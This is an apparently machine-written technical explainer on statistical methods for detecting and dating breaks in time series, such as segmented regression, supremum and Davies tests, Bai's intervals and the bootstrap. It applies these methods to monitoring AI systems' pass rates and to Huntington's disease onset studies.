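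Suppose a system refuses 90% of harmful requests until day 44, after which the rate falls by 0.5 percentage points a day. Somebody tests it every ten days from day 0 to day 80, and the readings have no noise. They are 90 up to day 40, then 87, 82, 77 and 72. Suppose the first guess for the break is day 50. The line fitted to the readings up to day 50 slopes slightly downwards, because it includes the 87, and reaches 88.43 on day 50. The line through the last three readings, extended back to day 50, gives 87. The jump between the lines at day 50, δ, is therefore −1.43, and the change in slope, γ, is −0.457. The new guess is 50 − δ/γ = 50 − 3.1 = 46.9. In the second round, the 87 belongs to the later line, so both lines fit perfectly and cross at day 44, the exact day of the change, even though the tests were ten days apart.

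Because real readings are noisy, the method can settle on a date that fits better than nearby dates but is not the best overall. Ghosh and Maiti use a related method that replaces the sharp corner with a smooth bend, and they recommend starting it from several guesses. Their method took about 5 milliseconds on a series of 500 readings, compared with 67 for grid search, and was about equally accurate. The difference does not matter for a single series, but it adds up when monitoring hundreds of endpoints or refitting thousands of simulated series.

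Outliers are another risk, since one reading taken during an outage can pull the fitted line towards it. *Robust bent line regression* (Zhang and Li, 2016) reduces this effect by replacing the squared errors in Muggeo's method with a measure based on ranks, which gives very large errors less weight. In one of the paper's examples, the top speed of mammals by body weight, sloths distort the ordinary fit.

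Muggeo (2008) describes *segmented*, a free package for the statistical language R that implements his method. According to its R-universe page, the package now fits jumps as well.

### Why the ordinary p-value is wrong

An ordinary p-value measures how often chance alone would produce an F this large at one date chosen in advance, but the grid search picks the date where F is largest. Even if nothing had changed, the search would find a date where the noise happened to be slightly higher on one side than on the other.

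If there was no break, τ has no true value, because the model is the same for every date. Standard likelihood theory therefore does not apply, as Piepho and Ogutu (2003) point out in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression*. The software will still print a date. When Ghosh and Maiti simulated series with no change in slope, their method returned dates scattered widely across the series, almost as widely with 500 readings as with 60. A date from a segmented regression therefore means little until a separate test has shown that there was a break.

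The econometrician Donald Andrews developed the supremum test, which compares the largest F over all admissible dates with a threshold that allows for the search. For one shifting coefficient, such as the level, the 5% threshold in large samples rises from the usual 3.84 to about 8.9 if the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the series.

The published thresholds differ slightly. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected a table from 1993. The error affected only tests with eight shifting coefficients, which raised false alarms 8.4% of the time instead of the intended 5%. He also recomputed the other entries with 100,000 simulations each, and got a threshold of 8.68 for one shifting coefficient. Anatolyev and Kosenok (2009), in *Another numerical method of finding critical values for the Andrews stability test*,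 calculated the same threshold directly and got 8.86, which is the better figure. The simulated value is too low partly because a simulation checks only a finite number of dates and can miss a peak between them.

The threshold also depends on how much of the series the search covers. According to Anatolyev and Kosenok, it is 8.04 if the search leaves out a quarter of the series at each end and 9.90 if it leaves out only 5%. An analyst should therefore choose the search range before looking at the results.

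In the example, leaving out 15% at each end allows breaks after readings 2 to 6, and an F of 72 is far above the critical value of 8.86. But the table assumes a long series, and this one has only eight readings. One simple check is to multiply the ordinary p-value by the number of dates tried. Even with all seven dates, this gives 7 × 0.00014 ≈ 0.001, which is a safe upper limit on the p-value if the noise is independent and normally distributed.

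The second check shuffles the scores instead of assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. If nothing changed and the readings are independent, every order of the eight scores is equally likely. There are 70 ways to choose which four weeks get the four highest scores. Only two, with the high scores all first or all last, produce an F as large as 72, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. This is much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.001, and the difference comes entirely from the assumption about the shape of the noise. With eight readings, shuffling cannot give a much smaller p-value, however large the drop is.

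For kinks, the usual choice is a test by the statistician Robert Davies. It computes an ordinary test statistic for a change in slope at each of several trial dates, takes the largest, M, and corrects its p-value for the search. If the statistic behaves like a standard normal variable at any one date, the corrected one-sided p-value is at most

P(Z > M) + V · e^(−M²/2) / √(8π)

Z is a standard normal variable, and V is the sum of the statistic's rises and falls, all counted as positive, between the first trial date and the last. The first term is the ordinary p-value. The second allows for the chance that the statistic rises above M between those dates, which is higher if the statistic varies a lot.

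For example, suppose the statistic rises from 0.5 to 3.0 and then falls to 1.0. V is 2.5 + 2.0 = 4.5, and the formula gives 0.0013 + 0.0100 = 0.0113. Doubling this to allow for kinks in either direction gives about 0.023, which is only moderately strong evidence, whereas the uncorrected value of 0.0027 looked overwhelming.

The manual for Muggeo's software, as reproduced by RDocumentation, recommends about ten trial dates and reports no important difference with more. It says the version of the test for ordinary linear models works even in small samples, while the version for other models, such as those for pass rates, relies on large samples. In *davies.test*, a newer page of the manual, Muggeo notes that another test in the package is more powerful, especially when the change is small compared with the noise.

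If the readings already had a trend before the break, Andrews's table does not apply, because the theory behind it assumes that the explanatory variables have no trend, and time has one. The analyst can instead simulate thousands of series with the same dates, trend and noise but no break, run the full search on each, and use as the threshold the value that only 5% of the resulting test statistics exceed. The software in Kim and Qu's *Rbreak* (2026) simulates thresholds for a supremum test and lets the analyst impose restrictions, such as the same slope before and after a jump.

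### Pass rates and unequal samples

Least squares treats every reading as equally precise, but pass rates often differ in precision. If prompts pass or fail independently, the standard error of a pass rate p from n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). An 80% pass rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points with 1,400 prompts and 4 points with 100.

A binomial model builds this in by working with the numbers of passes and failures. It usually applies the straight lines to the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps fitted pass rates between 0 and 100%. D'Angelo (2023), in *Advances in Kth nearest-neighbour clutter removal*, writes the segmented model in the general form that allows this, and Muggeo's method works for it too. The search is the same as before, except that the best date is the one that makes the observed counts most probable. In the example, the best date is again after the fourth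 reading, and the likelihood ratio statistic, which replaces F, is about 67, compared with the same threshold of 8.86.

The binomial formula can misestimate the noise. The true noise can be larger than the formula predicts when prompts resemble each other, as Kaplan's paraphrases do, and smaller when the battery is fixed, because a task that the model fails every week adds no variation. Comparing the predicted variance with the observed variance is a useful check. In the example, the formula predicts a variance of about 1.25 squared points around the two averages, close to the observed 7/6, or about 1.17. If the observed variance had been three times the prediction, the analyst would have needed to divide the test statistic by three.

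An analyst who prefers least squares can get nearly the same result by weighting each reading by its number of prompts. Suppose a fault cut the fifth Sunday's run to 100 prompts, and the score was still 74%. That reading would get a fourteenth of the normal weight. A break after the fourth reading would still have a squared error of 7, but the error for a break after the fifth would fall from 40.8 to about 10. The drop would be as certain as before, since three full readings still show it. Its date would be much less certain, because a system that still passed 80.5% of prompts could easily score 74% on a run of 100.

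### Uneven spacing

Monitoring data usually have missing weeks, and extra readings after an alarm. The regression can handle this if t is the actual time of each reading, not its position in the list. But some software for estimating break dates requires evenly spaced data. Bennedsen and colleagues had 24,259 measurements of ocean sediment, typically about 2,800 years apart but with one gap of 115,000 years. They averaged the measurements within intervals of equal length and filled the empty intervals by linear interpolation. They warn that long intervals discard data and short ones create artificial data.

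Both problems are worse when the main goal is to date the change. If somebody averages hourly readings into weeks, a change that could have been dated to within an hour can only be dated to within a week or so. Filling a gap can even change the apparent shape of the break. If the system jumped during a month without monitoring, the filled-in readings would slope smoothly from the old level to the new one, and the jump would look like a gradual decline. It is better to keep the original times and leave the gap empty.

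### Autocorrelation

The analysis so far assumes that the noise in one reading is unrelated to the noise in the next. In practice, a reading that is too high often follows another that is too high, a pattern called autocorrelation. Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to 3 points between servers. If a provider keeps a customer on the same server for several days, the readings from those days will all share the same error, and a move to another server will look like a small jump.

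Autocorrelation is usually measured by ρ (rho), the correlation between the errors of neighbouring readings. Over a long series, it multiplies the variance of an average by about

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

This is 1.5 for ρ = 0.2 and 9 for ρ = 0.8. As a rough guide, dividing the example's F of 72 by these numbers gives 48 and 8. The evidence for a break would still be well above the threshold of 8.86 with mild autocorrelation, but would fall below it with strong autocorrelation.

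A break and autocorrelation can look alike. Without a break in the model, the errors in the example are four positive numbers followed by four negative ones, and the estimate of ρ is 0.43. Adding the break changes the estimate to −0.25. Ghosh and Maiti therefore fit the break, estimate ρ from the remaining errors, subtract ρ times the previous reading from each reading to remove the correlation, and fit the break again, repeating these steps until the estimates settle. When readings are unevenly spaced, the correlation should depend on the time between them. For example, if it is 0.8 after one day, it could be 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, after a week.

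The best evidence on how well such corrections work comes from public health. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated 800 scenarios with 10,000 series each. The series had 6 to 100 points, with the interruption in the middle and ρ between 0 and 0.8. Every method they tested estimated the jump and the kink correctly on average, but nearly all underestimated ρ, especially in short series. As a result, their standard errors were too small, and their 95% confidence intervals for the jump and kink usually contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

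For series with fewer than 12 points, Turner and colleagues preferred ordinary least squares, which ignores autocorrelation, because methods that try to correct for it did even worse. For longer series they preferred restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which estimates the autocorrelation along with the lines and underestimates it less than the other methods do. They advised against relying on the Durbin-Watson test, the standard check for autocorrelation, unless the series is long. With 48 points and a true ρ of 0.2, the test detected autocorrelation in only 7% of simulations and wrongly indicated none in 63%. With fewer than 12 points it never detected any.

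The choice of method also matters with real data. Turner and colleagues give the example of a hospital that started to clean rooms with bleach and recorded infections for 10 months before and 24 months after. The p-value for the immediate drop in infections ranged from 0.002 to 0.095, depending on the method. They also compared six methods in a reanalysis of 190 published series. The two methods that differed most gave conflicting results on statistical significance in about a fifth of the series for the jump and a quarter for the kink. The median estimate of ρ was 0.2 with REML but about 0.05 with two other methods. They recommend choosing the method before seeing the results.

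Both studies treated the date of the interruption as known, so their results are probably optimistic for cases where the date must also be estimated. Ghosh and Maiti did estimate it. With 500 readings and a ρ of 0.8, their 95% intervals contained the true date only 26% of the time when they ignored the autocorrelation, and 58% when they modelled it.

The eight-week example is also easier than most real cases. Its drop is about six times the typical noise in a reading, whereas the median jump in the 190 published series was about 1.5 times the noise, and the largest in the simulations was twice the noise. Eight readings are far too few to estimate ρ, so the estimate would have to come from elsewhere, such as a long run of earlier readings from the same endpoint or repeated readings of an unchanged downloaded model. Readings of a downloaded model would not show any correlation that comes from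 the provider's servers.

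## How precisely the date can be known

In the eight-week example, the grid search put the drop in the coding assistant's pass rate between the fourth Sunday and the fifth. Noise can make a reading from before the change look like one from after it, so the search may have picked the wrong gap. Even if it picked the right one, the change could have come at any time in those seven days.

### The error in dating a jump

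Suppose a monitor sends 200 prompts a day to a system that passes 80% of them. The measured daily pass rate has a binomial standard deviation σ of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.83 percentage points. Then the pass rate drops by 6 points overnight, and the analyst searches for the best-fitting date.

If a trial date is k days too late, k readings from after the drop fall on the wrong side of the break. Each misses its line by about 6 extra points, which adds 36k to the squared error. Noise can offset this penalty, because it changes the squared error by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2 × 6 × 2.83 × √k, or about 34√k. For a date one day off, the penalty is 36 and the standard deviation is 34, so the search will quite often pick the wrong day. Errors of nine days are rare because the penalty rises to 324 while the standard deviation rises only to 102.

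For a jump of any size δ, the penalty overtakes the noise at k = 4σ²/δ². The econometrician Jushan Bai worked out the whole distribution of the error. Bai (1993), in *Least Squares Estimation of a Shift in Linear Processes*, covers a jump between two flat levels, and Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*, covers regressions with trends. If the noise is the same before and after a jump between flat levels, the approximate 95% interval is

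estimated date ± 11σ²/δ² readings

For the 6-point drop, σ²/δ² is 8/36, and the interval is ±2.4 days. For a 3-point drop it is ±9.8 days, because halving the drop makes the interval four times as wide. The full formula rounds each of these figures down to a whole number of readings and adds one, which gives ±3 and ±10 days.

The formula does not include the length of the series, so extending the monitoring from 60 days to 600 would barely narrow the interval. Readings from months before the break help estimate the old level, but they fall on the same side of every plausible date and so cannot distinguish between those dates. The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) explains that only readings near the break matter for dating it.

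Grønneberg, Hermansen and Hjort (2014), in *Estimation, Inference and Model Selection for Jump Regression Models*, express this as a rate. With n readings, the error in the break date, as a share of the whole series, shrinks like 1/n. Since 1/n of a series of n readings is one reading, the error in days stays about the same as the series gets longer.

Large errors in the estimated date are also less rare than they would be for an ordinary average, because the errors follow Bai's distribution rather than a normal one. A 99% interval is 1.8 times as wide as a 95% interval under Bai's distribution, compared with 1.3 times under a normal distribution.

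### The error in dating a kink

The estimated date of a kink is where the two fitted lines cross, so its error depends on how well the analyst knows the height of each line at that point. Suppose there are n evenly spaced readings, with n/2 on each side of the kink.

1. A line fitted to m evenly spaced readings is most certain in the middle of its range, where its height has variance σ²/m. At either end, uncertainty about the slope adds another 3σ²/m, for a total of 4σ²/m.
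2. The lines meet at the end of one range and the start of the other. With m = n/2, each has a variance of 8σ²/n there, so the difference between their heights has a variance of 16σ²/n and a standard error of 4σ/√n.
3. After the kink, the lines separate by |γ| points a day. An error of one point in their relative height therefore moves the crossing by 1/|γ| days.

Together these give

standard error of the date = 4σ/(|γ|√n)

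With 200 prompts a day for 60 days and a kink of 0.2 points a day, the standard error of the estimated date is 4 × 2.83 / (0.2 × √60), or about 7 days, which gives a 95% interval of about ±14 days. The pass rate has fallen by 6 points by the last day. The same monitor could date a jump of that size to within ±2.4 days.

A kink can be dated more precisely with a longer series. Over 240 days, with the kink still in the middle, the standard error would be 3.7 days. This agrees with the rate in *Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System* (2018), where the error as a share of the series shrinks in proportion to 1/n^1.5 for a series of length n. But the trends before and after the kink both have to stay straight throughout, and in this example the pass rate would have to fall steadily for four months, from 80% to 56%.

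Quadrupling the number of prompts a day cuts the interval for a jump to a quarter of its width, but only halves the standard error for a kink. The monitor would need about 10,700 prompts a day to bring the standard error in the 60-day example down to one day.

### How to spread the prompts

A monitor that can afford r prompts a day could use them for one large reading or for many small ones. With k readings a day, each has r/k prompts and a variance of k·p(1 − p)/r, where p is the pass rate. Bai's half-width is then 11k·p(1 − p)/(δ²r) readings. Dividing by k readings a day gives

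half-width in days = 11p(1 − p) / (δ²r)

Here δ is a proportion, so a 6-point drop is 0.06. The number of readings cancels out, so grouping them does not change this part of the error. Eo and Morley (2015) make the same point about economic data in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*. An interval contains three times as many readings with monthly data as with quarterly data, but covers the same calendar period.

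The uncertainty is really a number of prompts, 11p(1 − p)/δ² on each side of the break. For a system that passes 80% of its prompts, this gives:

| Drop | Prompts on each side | With 50 a day | With 200 a day | With 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 122 | ±2.4 days | ±15 hours | ±3 hours |
| 6 points | 489 | ±9.8 days | ±2.4 days | ±12 hours |
| 3 points | 1,956 | ±39 days | ±9.8 days | ±2 days |
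| 1 point | 17,600 | ±352 days | ±88 days | ±18 days |

Grouping tasks still matters because it leaves gaps between readings. The coding assistant attempted 1,400 tasks every Sunday, an average of 200 a day. For its 6.5-point drop, the formula gives ±2.1 days, but with weekly readings the drop could have happened at any time between two Sundays. Spreading the 1,400 tasks evenly over the week would have dated the drop to within about two days either way.

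The best schedule therefore runs small batches of prompts at short intervals. To plan one, the analyst chooses the smallest drop worth dating, δ, and an acceptable half-width for the date range, h, in days. The monitor then needs r = 11p(1 − p)/(δ²h) prompts a day, with gaps no longer than h. Dating a 3-point drop to within a day either way takes about 1,960 prompts a day. Once the gaps are much shorter than h, shortening them further adds little precision. For example, hourly readings would hardly help with a 3-point drop whose date is uncertain by ten days.

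A weekly battery of behavioural tests makes sense alongside an hourly probe, because the probe supplies the date. If the service offers no usable probe, or the change is in what users ask, the date has to come from the behavioural readings, and taking them only weekly loses much of the precision they could give.

If a fixed battery of 1,400 tasks is split into seven daily portions, Tuesday's portion could be harder than Monday's, which would look like a weekly cycle in the system. Assigning the tasks to portions at random and keeping the same portions every week lets the regression estimate a separate level for each portion.

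Choosing a better measure can help more than adding prompts, because the half-width shrinks with the square of the jump but only in proportion to the number of prompts. Suppose the 6-point drop comes entirely from database tasks, which make up a fifth of the battery and fall from 80% to 50%. There are only 40 of these a day, but the half-width for their 30-point drop is 11 × 0.16 / (0.3² × 40), or about half a day, compared with 2.4 days for the whole battery. The monitor has to run these tasks several times a day to get this benefit. The analyst also needs a reason to single them out that doesn't come from the same readings, because trying fifty subsets and keeping the one with the sharpest drop gives an interval that is too narrow.

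Fitting one date to several measures can also narrow the interval. If two measures with independent noise jump at the same moment, the half-width in readings becomes 11/(δ₁²/σ₁² + δ₂²/σ₂²). Adding a second measure with a 3-point drop and the same noise would narrow the interval for the 6-point drop from ±2.4 to ±2.0 days. If the two measures changed on different days, the joint date could be wrong for both.

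### Inside a gap

Chauvin and colleagues could date the introduction of OpenAI's 16-token minimum only to the hour between 16:00 and 17:00. Their measurements had essentially no noise, because requests for one token worked before the change and returned an error message after it. With σ = 0, Bai's formula gives an interval of zero width, but the change could have happened at any time in that hour. One more request at 16:30 would have narrowed the window to 30 minutes.

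If the change is equally likely to have happened at any moment in the gap between two readings, the midpoint is the best estimate, with a standard error of the gap's length divided by √12. That is about 17 minutes for hourly readings and two days for weekly ones. Any more precise date for a jump has to come from evidence other than the readings.

A kink can sometimes be dated more precisely. Suppose a system has long passed 80% of its prompts and still does on day 28, but passes 78% on day 35 and 74.5% on day 42. The pass rate fell 3.5 points in the last seven days, or 0.5 points a day. At that rate, the drop from 80% to 78% took four days, so the decline began on day 31.

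This assumes that the decline was linear and began without a jump. A sudden drop of 1.5 points on day 34, followed by the same slope, would produce the same three readings. So would other combinations of jump and slope for every other date in the gap. If the decline instead started slowly and grew with the square of the time elapsed, it would have begun around day 24, which is outside the gap. The reading on day 28 would then have been 79.8%, which is indistinguishable from 80%.

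Noise also affects the extrapolated date. With 1,400 prompts per reading, the standard error of the day-31 estimate is nearly four days, even if the old level of 80% is exact and the decline is perfectly straight. That makes it less precise than the midpoint of the gap, whose standard error was two days. Extrapolation becomes useful when the readings are much less noisy, or when many of them are taken during the decline.

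### Where the approximations fail

Bai's formula assumes that there was a break, so a supremum test has to come first. But passing that test does not make the interval reliable. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval really contains the true date in a long series. The answer depends on δ√n/σ, which combines the size of the jump with the number of readings:

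| δ√n/σ | Break midway | Break a fifth of the way in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 48% |
| 8 | 86% | 79% |
| 12 | 93% | 91% |
| 16 | 94% | 93% |

In the 60-day example, δ√n/σ is 16.4 for the 6-point drop, and the interval of ±2.4 days contains the true date about as often as its stated confidence level implies. For the 3-point drop, δ√n/σ is 8.2, and the interval of ±9.8 days contains the true date only about 86% of the time. Yet a standard test would detect a break of that size midway through the period in about 95% of cases.

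A longer series improves the coverage. With 128 days of readings, δ√n/σ for the 3-point drop would be 12 and the coverage about 93%. The interval would be hardly any narrower, but it would miss the true date half as often.

Small jumps are hard to date because the search compares many possible dates, and chance variation can make one far from the true date fit best. *Asymptotic properties of Bayesian inference in linear regression with a structural break* (2022) notes that the distribution of the estimated date then tends to have three peaks, one at the true date and one near each end of the series, where a few odd readings can look like a separate level. An estimate near an end can also have a narrow interval, because the average of three or four readings can differ a lot from the rest by chance, and the formula treats that difference as a large jump.

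When the jump is very large, the formula fails, but harmlessly. For the coding assistant's weekly readings, it gives ±0.3 readings, which has no practical meaning because no readings were taken between the two Sundays, so the right answer is the whole gap between them. Bai expected the formula to give too wide an interval for large jumps and suggested using it as a conservative interval.

A break close to either end of the series is harder to date because one of the two levels is estimated from few readings. *Dating the Break in High-Dimensional Data* (Wang and Shao, 2020) studies a change that affects many measures at once. In its approximation, the spread of the error is nearly three times as large for a break a tenth of the way through as for one in the middle. The kink formula also gives a larger error near the ends. If only 12 of the 60 days come after the kink, the standard error rises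 from 7 days to 9, which is most of the 12 days since the kink, and the formula is no longer a good guide. This matters for monitoring because people usually want to date a change soon after it happens. Computing an interval because an alarm has gone off adds a further distortion.

Correlated noise reduces the precision most. Bai's results imply that, if the correlation decays geometrically from ρ between neighbouring observations, the half-width grows by the same factor as the variance of an average, (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). For the 6-point drop, ±2.4 days becomes ±3.7 days at ρ = 0.2 and ±22 days at ρ = 0.8. *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about the Break Date in Structural Change Models* (2018) reports simulations of one model with strongly correlated noise in which Bai's 95% interval contained the true date less than 90% of the time, even for moderate jumps.

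The estimate of σ can make this worse. Fang, Li and Siegmund (2016), in *Segmentation and Estimation of Change-Point Models*, estimate the variance as half the average squared difference between consecutive readings, which has the advantage that a jump affects only one difference. They warn that the method is unsuitable for autocorrelated readings, because consecutive readings that share an error differ too little. With ρ = 0.8, the estimate would be only a fifth of the true variance. Somebody who used it and also left out the factor of 9 would report an interval 45 times too narrow.

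### Inverted tests and the bootstrap

Bai's interval extends the same distance on either side of the estimate, however clear-cut the readings near the break are. An alternative is to test every possible date in turn and keep those that the readings do not rule out. Statisticians call this inverting a test. Eo and Morley do it with the likelihood ratio, which for a jump with constant noise is

LR(date) = (squared error for that date − smallest squared error) / σ²

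The 95% set contains every date for which LR is at most 7.35. The limit is 5.94 for a 90% set and 10.59 for a 99% set.

In the eight-week example, the second-best date for the change is after the fifth Sunday. Its LR is (40.8 − 7) / (7/6), or 29, so the set excludes it and only one gap remains. If the fifth Sunday's run were cut to 100 prompts, its LR would be only about 2.5, and the 95% set would cover two weeks. The limits come from large-sample theory, so they are only a rough guide with eight readings.

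Elliott and Müller construct a confidence set by inverting a different test. For each date, they fit a break there and check the readings for signs of a break anywhere else. If they find any, they drop that date from the set. The method is designed to stay accurate however small the jump is, but the set often contains a great many dates.

Eo and Morley compared the three methods on 1,000 simulated series of 500 readings, with a jump of 1.06 times the noise. By coincidence, this is almost exactly a 3-point drop in a system that passes 80% of 200 prompts a day, so each reading can stand for one day:

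| 95% method | Contained the true date | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted likelihood ratio | 97% | 14 days |
| Bai's interval | 97% | 23 days |
| Elliott and Müller's set | 95% | 43 days |

The likelihood ratio is the best choice in this comparison because it gives the shortest sets without losing coverage. In a short series with a small jump, a long set may accurately reflect how uncertain the date is. *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Change-Points Models* (2018) gives an example in which Bai's interval was 55 readings long and missed the true date, while Elliott and Müller's 95% set contained it but was 95 readings long.

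The likelihood ratio can also give a probability for each gap. If all dates were equally likely beforehand and the gaps have the same length, a gap's probability is its value of e^(−LR/2) divided by the sum of those values over all gaps. In the example with the shortened run, the gap before the fifth Sunday gets about 78% and the gap after it 22%. This is more informative than listing both gaps as having passed a test. *Asymptotic properties of Bayesian inference in linear regression with a structural break* reports that sets built from such probabilities behave much like inverted likelihood ratio sets, with slightly lower coverage in short series or for small jumps.

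Real monitoring data often have missing days, readings of different sizes and correlated noise, which simple formulas handle badly. A bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation:

1. Fit the model and record the break date, the levels and the behaviour of the noise.
2. Simulate a new series from that model, with the same reading times and the same number of prompts in each reading.
3. Search for the break in the simulated series, and note how far the estimate is from the date used in the simulation.
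4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and use the middle 95% of the errors to build the interval.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Structural Shifts and Estimating Change-Points in Interval-Based Time Series*, used a bootstrap of this kind to get intervals for a model of daily share prices in which each day's readings depend on the previous day's. *Bootstrapping confidence intervals for the change-point of time series* (2007) develops the theory for dependent series. The analyst can resample the errors in blocks of several days to keep neighbouring errors together.

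The bootstrap is weakest at step 1, because the search tends to pick a date where noise exaggerates the jump. The simulated jumps are then too large and too easy to date. If a jump barely passes the supremum test, it is worth repeating the simulation with a smaller jump to see how much the interval widens.

None of these methods can replace missing readings, and an outsider usually cannot take them later. An outsider who finds a drop between two Sundays cannot go back and test on the Wednesday. Once an update has replaced the old system, more testing only makes the estimate of the new level more precise, and Bai's interval would still be ±2.4 days even if both levels were known exactly. A company that has kept every version of its own system can rerun them. If one version caused a lasting drop, the company can find it among a thousand in about ten tests by repeated halving. Outsiders can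 do the same only if the provider still serves the old versions under separate names. Otherwise they need replies from that week that somebody, perhaps another customer, saved.

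## Tying the break to an event that was never observed

If nobody saved replies from the missing week, the date of a single change may stay uncertain by days. But when many systems each changed at an unrecorded time, an analyst can still learn what such changes usually do without dating any of them exactly. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how a disease progresses after an onset that fell between two visits.

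Chu, Zhang and Tu (2019), in *Distribution-free estimation of local growth rates around interval censored anchoring events*, call such an event an anchoring event, because it sets the zero point of a patient's timeline. For example, working out how fast a tumour has grown since it formed requires some idea of when it formed. They distinguish this kind of estimation from the usual change-point problem, where the analyst wants the date itself.

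An anchored model sets the break date τ of a segmented regression equal to E, the time of the event. The analyst knows only that E is after V, the time of the last check that did not show the event, and no later than U, the time of the first check that did.

### The three equations

The Huntington's disease model that Zhan and colleagues published in October 2026 follows several test scores per person. For a single score, its first equation describes what would happen if the disease never began:

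M∞(t) = X(t)·β + Z(t)·a + ε(t)

X(t) contains what the researchers know about the person, such as age, education and time in the study, and β contains the average effect of each. The term a is a random effect, a personal deviation from the average. Somebody who always scores five points more than similar people has an a of 5. Z(t) determines how a affects the score at time t, and is 1 if a shifts all of a person's scores equally. ε(t) is noise.

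The next equation gives the hazard, the rate at which the event happens among people who have not had it yet:

λ(t) = λ0(t)·exp(θx·X(t) + θa·a + θM·M∞(t))

A hazard of 0.1 a year means slightly under 10% of these people will have the event in the next year. λ0(t) is a baseline hazard that can rise or fall over time, and the θs measure how much each factor raises or lowers the hazard relative to that baseline. If θM is negative, people with low scores tend to have an earlier onset.

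The last equation adds the break:

ME(t) = M∞(t) + I(t > E)·g(t − E)

As in the segmented model, I(t > E) is 0 up to the event and 1 after it. The function g describes how the added change depends on the time since the event. Zhan and colleagues used g(t − E) = γ(t − E), which gives a kink. Setting g to a constant δ would give a jump.

The scores can affect the timing of the event, and the event can affect later scores. Something similar may happen with AI systems. ChatGPT handled users in distress badly in August 2025, and OpenAI replaced the model in October with one trained to do better. An analyst who ignored the hazard equation would treat the timing of that update as unrelated to the scores before it.

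### Integrating over the bracket

If E were known, the probability of one person's data would be the product of three factors: the probability of the scores before the event, the probability of an event at that time given those scores, and the probability of the scores after it. When E could be any time in the bracket, the model adds up the product over all of them:

L = f(before) × ∫ f(after | E = t)·f(t | before) dt, for t from V to U

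For people with no onset by their last visit, the probability of reaching that visit without the event replaces the integral. The personal deviation a is also unobserved, so the model averages L over its possible values. The fitted parameters are those that maximize the product of these averages across everyone in the study.

The software approximates the integral with a weighted sum of values at 20 time points within each bracket. Zhan and colleagues use the midpoint, (V + U)/2, only to get starting values for the search. Randomly changing those starting values by up to 50% changed the final regression estimates by less than 0.1%.

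Analysts often skip the integral and assume that each event happened at the midpoint of its interval. Chu and colleagues tested this shortcut on simulated children who had a growth spurt at about age 12 and saw a doctor at irregular times, roughly every two years. The midpoint method misestimated the growth rate before the spurt by about 11% and the rate after it by about 7%. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals for the two rates contained the true value about 90% of the time with 100 children, but only 68% and 70% of the time with 800, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around biased estimates.

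The midpoint failed because nearly all the spurts came between ages 11.3 and 12.2. A child seen at 11.8 and again at 13.9 got a midpoint of 12.85, later than almost any spurt in the simulation. If events are equally likely at any point in a bracket, the midpoint is right on average, and using it does little harm to a straight-line fit.

Chu and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of event times from the brackets alone, since many overlapping brackets show where the events cluster. For each child, they then replace the unknown time since the spurt with its average over that child's bracket. This reduced the bias to less than 0.5% in the same simulations, and the intervals covered the true rates about 95% of the time. In real data on 360 children, the midpoint method estimated that boys' shoulders shrank by 4 cm a year before the spurt, while the new method estimated that they grew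 by 1.4 cm a year.

In a follow-up, *Stochastic Functional Estimates in Longitudinal Models with Interval-Censored Anchoring Events*, Chu, Zhang and Tu (2020) added individual deviations to the model and compared its estimates with those from the same data with every event time known. The estimates varied 1 to 12% more when each event was known only to fall within an interval. With hundreds of events, intervals can be almost as good as exact dates for estimating the average change after an event.

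### What the Huntington's study found

Zhan and colleagues first tested their model on 1,000 simulated data sets of 400 people and 1,000 of 800. Each person had two scores, measured about once per unit of time, and an event after which both scores fell 0.4 points per unit faster. With 400 people, the estimates of this change had no visible bias and a standard deviation of 0.011 for one score and 0.015 for the other. The 95% intervals for the model's coefficients contained the true values between 93.5% and 95.6% of the time. The researchers generated the data from the same model they then fitted, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold.

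The real data came from PREDICT-HD, a study that followed carriers of the Huntington's gene from 2002 to 2014. A trained assessor examined their movements at scheduled visits and recorded onset when more than 99% confident that the signs were unmistakable. Excluding people who had onset at the first visit or only one assessment left 983 people and 5,694 observations.

Scores on a word-reading test fell by 0.86 points per year before onset and 2.92 points per year after it, a difference of 2.07 (95% interval 1.47 to 2.66). On a processing-speed test that involves matching symbols to digits, the decline went from 0.55 to 1.86 points per year. Lower scores on the symbol test also predicted earlier onset. Each extra point was associated with a hazard of onset about 5% lower, and ten extra points with one about 38% lower. The word-reading score had no clear effect on the timing of onset.

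The acceleration is well established, but the evidence that it begins at onset is weaker. The model fits each person's decline with one straight line before E and another after it, so the decline can speed up only at E. If the decline steepened gradually over ten years, the fit would still show a kink at onset. An analyst could check for this by allowing a curve before E and seeing whether the kink remains. Zhan and colleagues suggest flexible curves as an extension but have not fitted them.

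A second set of simulations tested cases where the break and the event do not coincide. The scores changed at E + d, where E is the time of the event and d is a random number with a mean of zero. A variance of 0.25 in d left the results largely unaffected, but a variance of 1 made the estimates and intervals noticeably less accurate.

The corresponding standard deviations are 0.5 and 1, and the simulated visits were about one unit apart. So the method tolerated breaks that typically fell half a visit interval from the event, but not a full interval. With a weekly battery, those distances would be about three and a half and seven days. The exact limit probably depends on the size of the change and the length of the follow-up, so an analyst with a different schedule should repeat the simulation.

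### The date of one subject's event

None of the Huntington's results is a date. The method estimates the average change after onset, and the likelihood sums over each person's possible onset times without choosing one. But the same integral contains a distribution for E within each bracket. Dividing the contribution of each time t by the total gives

p(t) = f(after | E = t)·f(t | before) / ∫ f(after | E = s)·f(s | before) ds

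with s running from V to U. If there are personal deviations, the top and the bottom each have to be averaged over a, weighted by how well each value of a fits the scores before the event. Chu and colleagues compute weights of this kind for every child while fitting their model, as a step towards the average growth rates.

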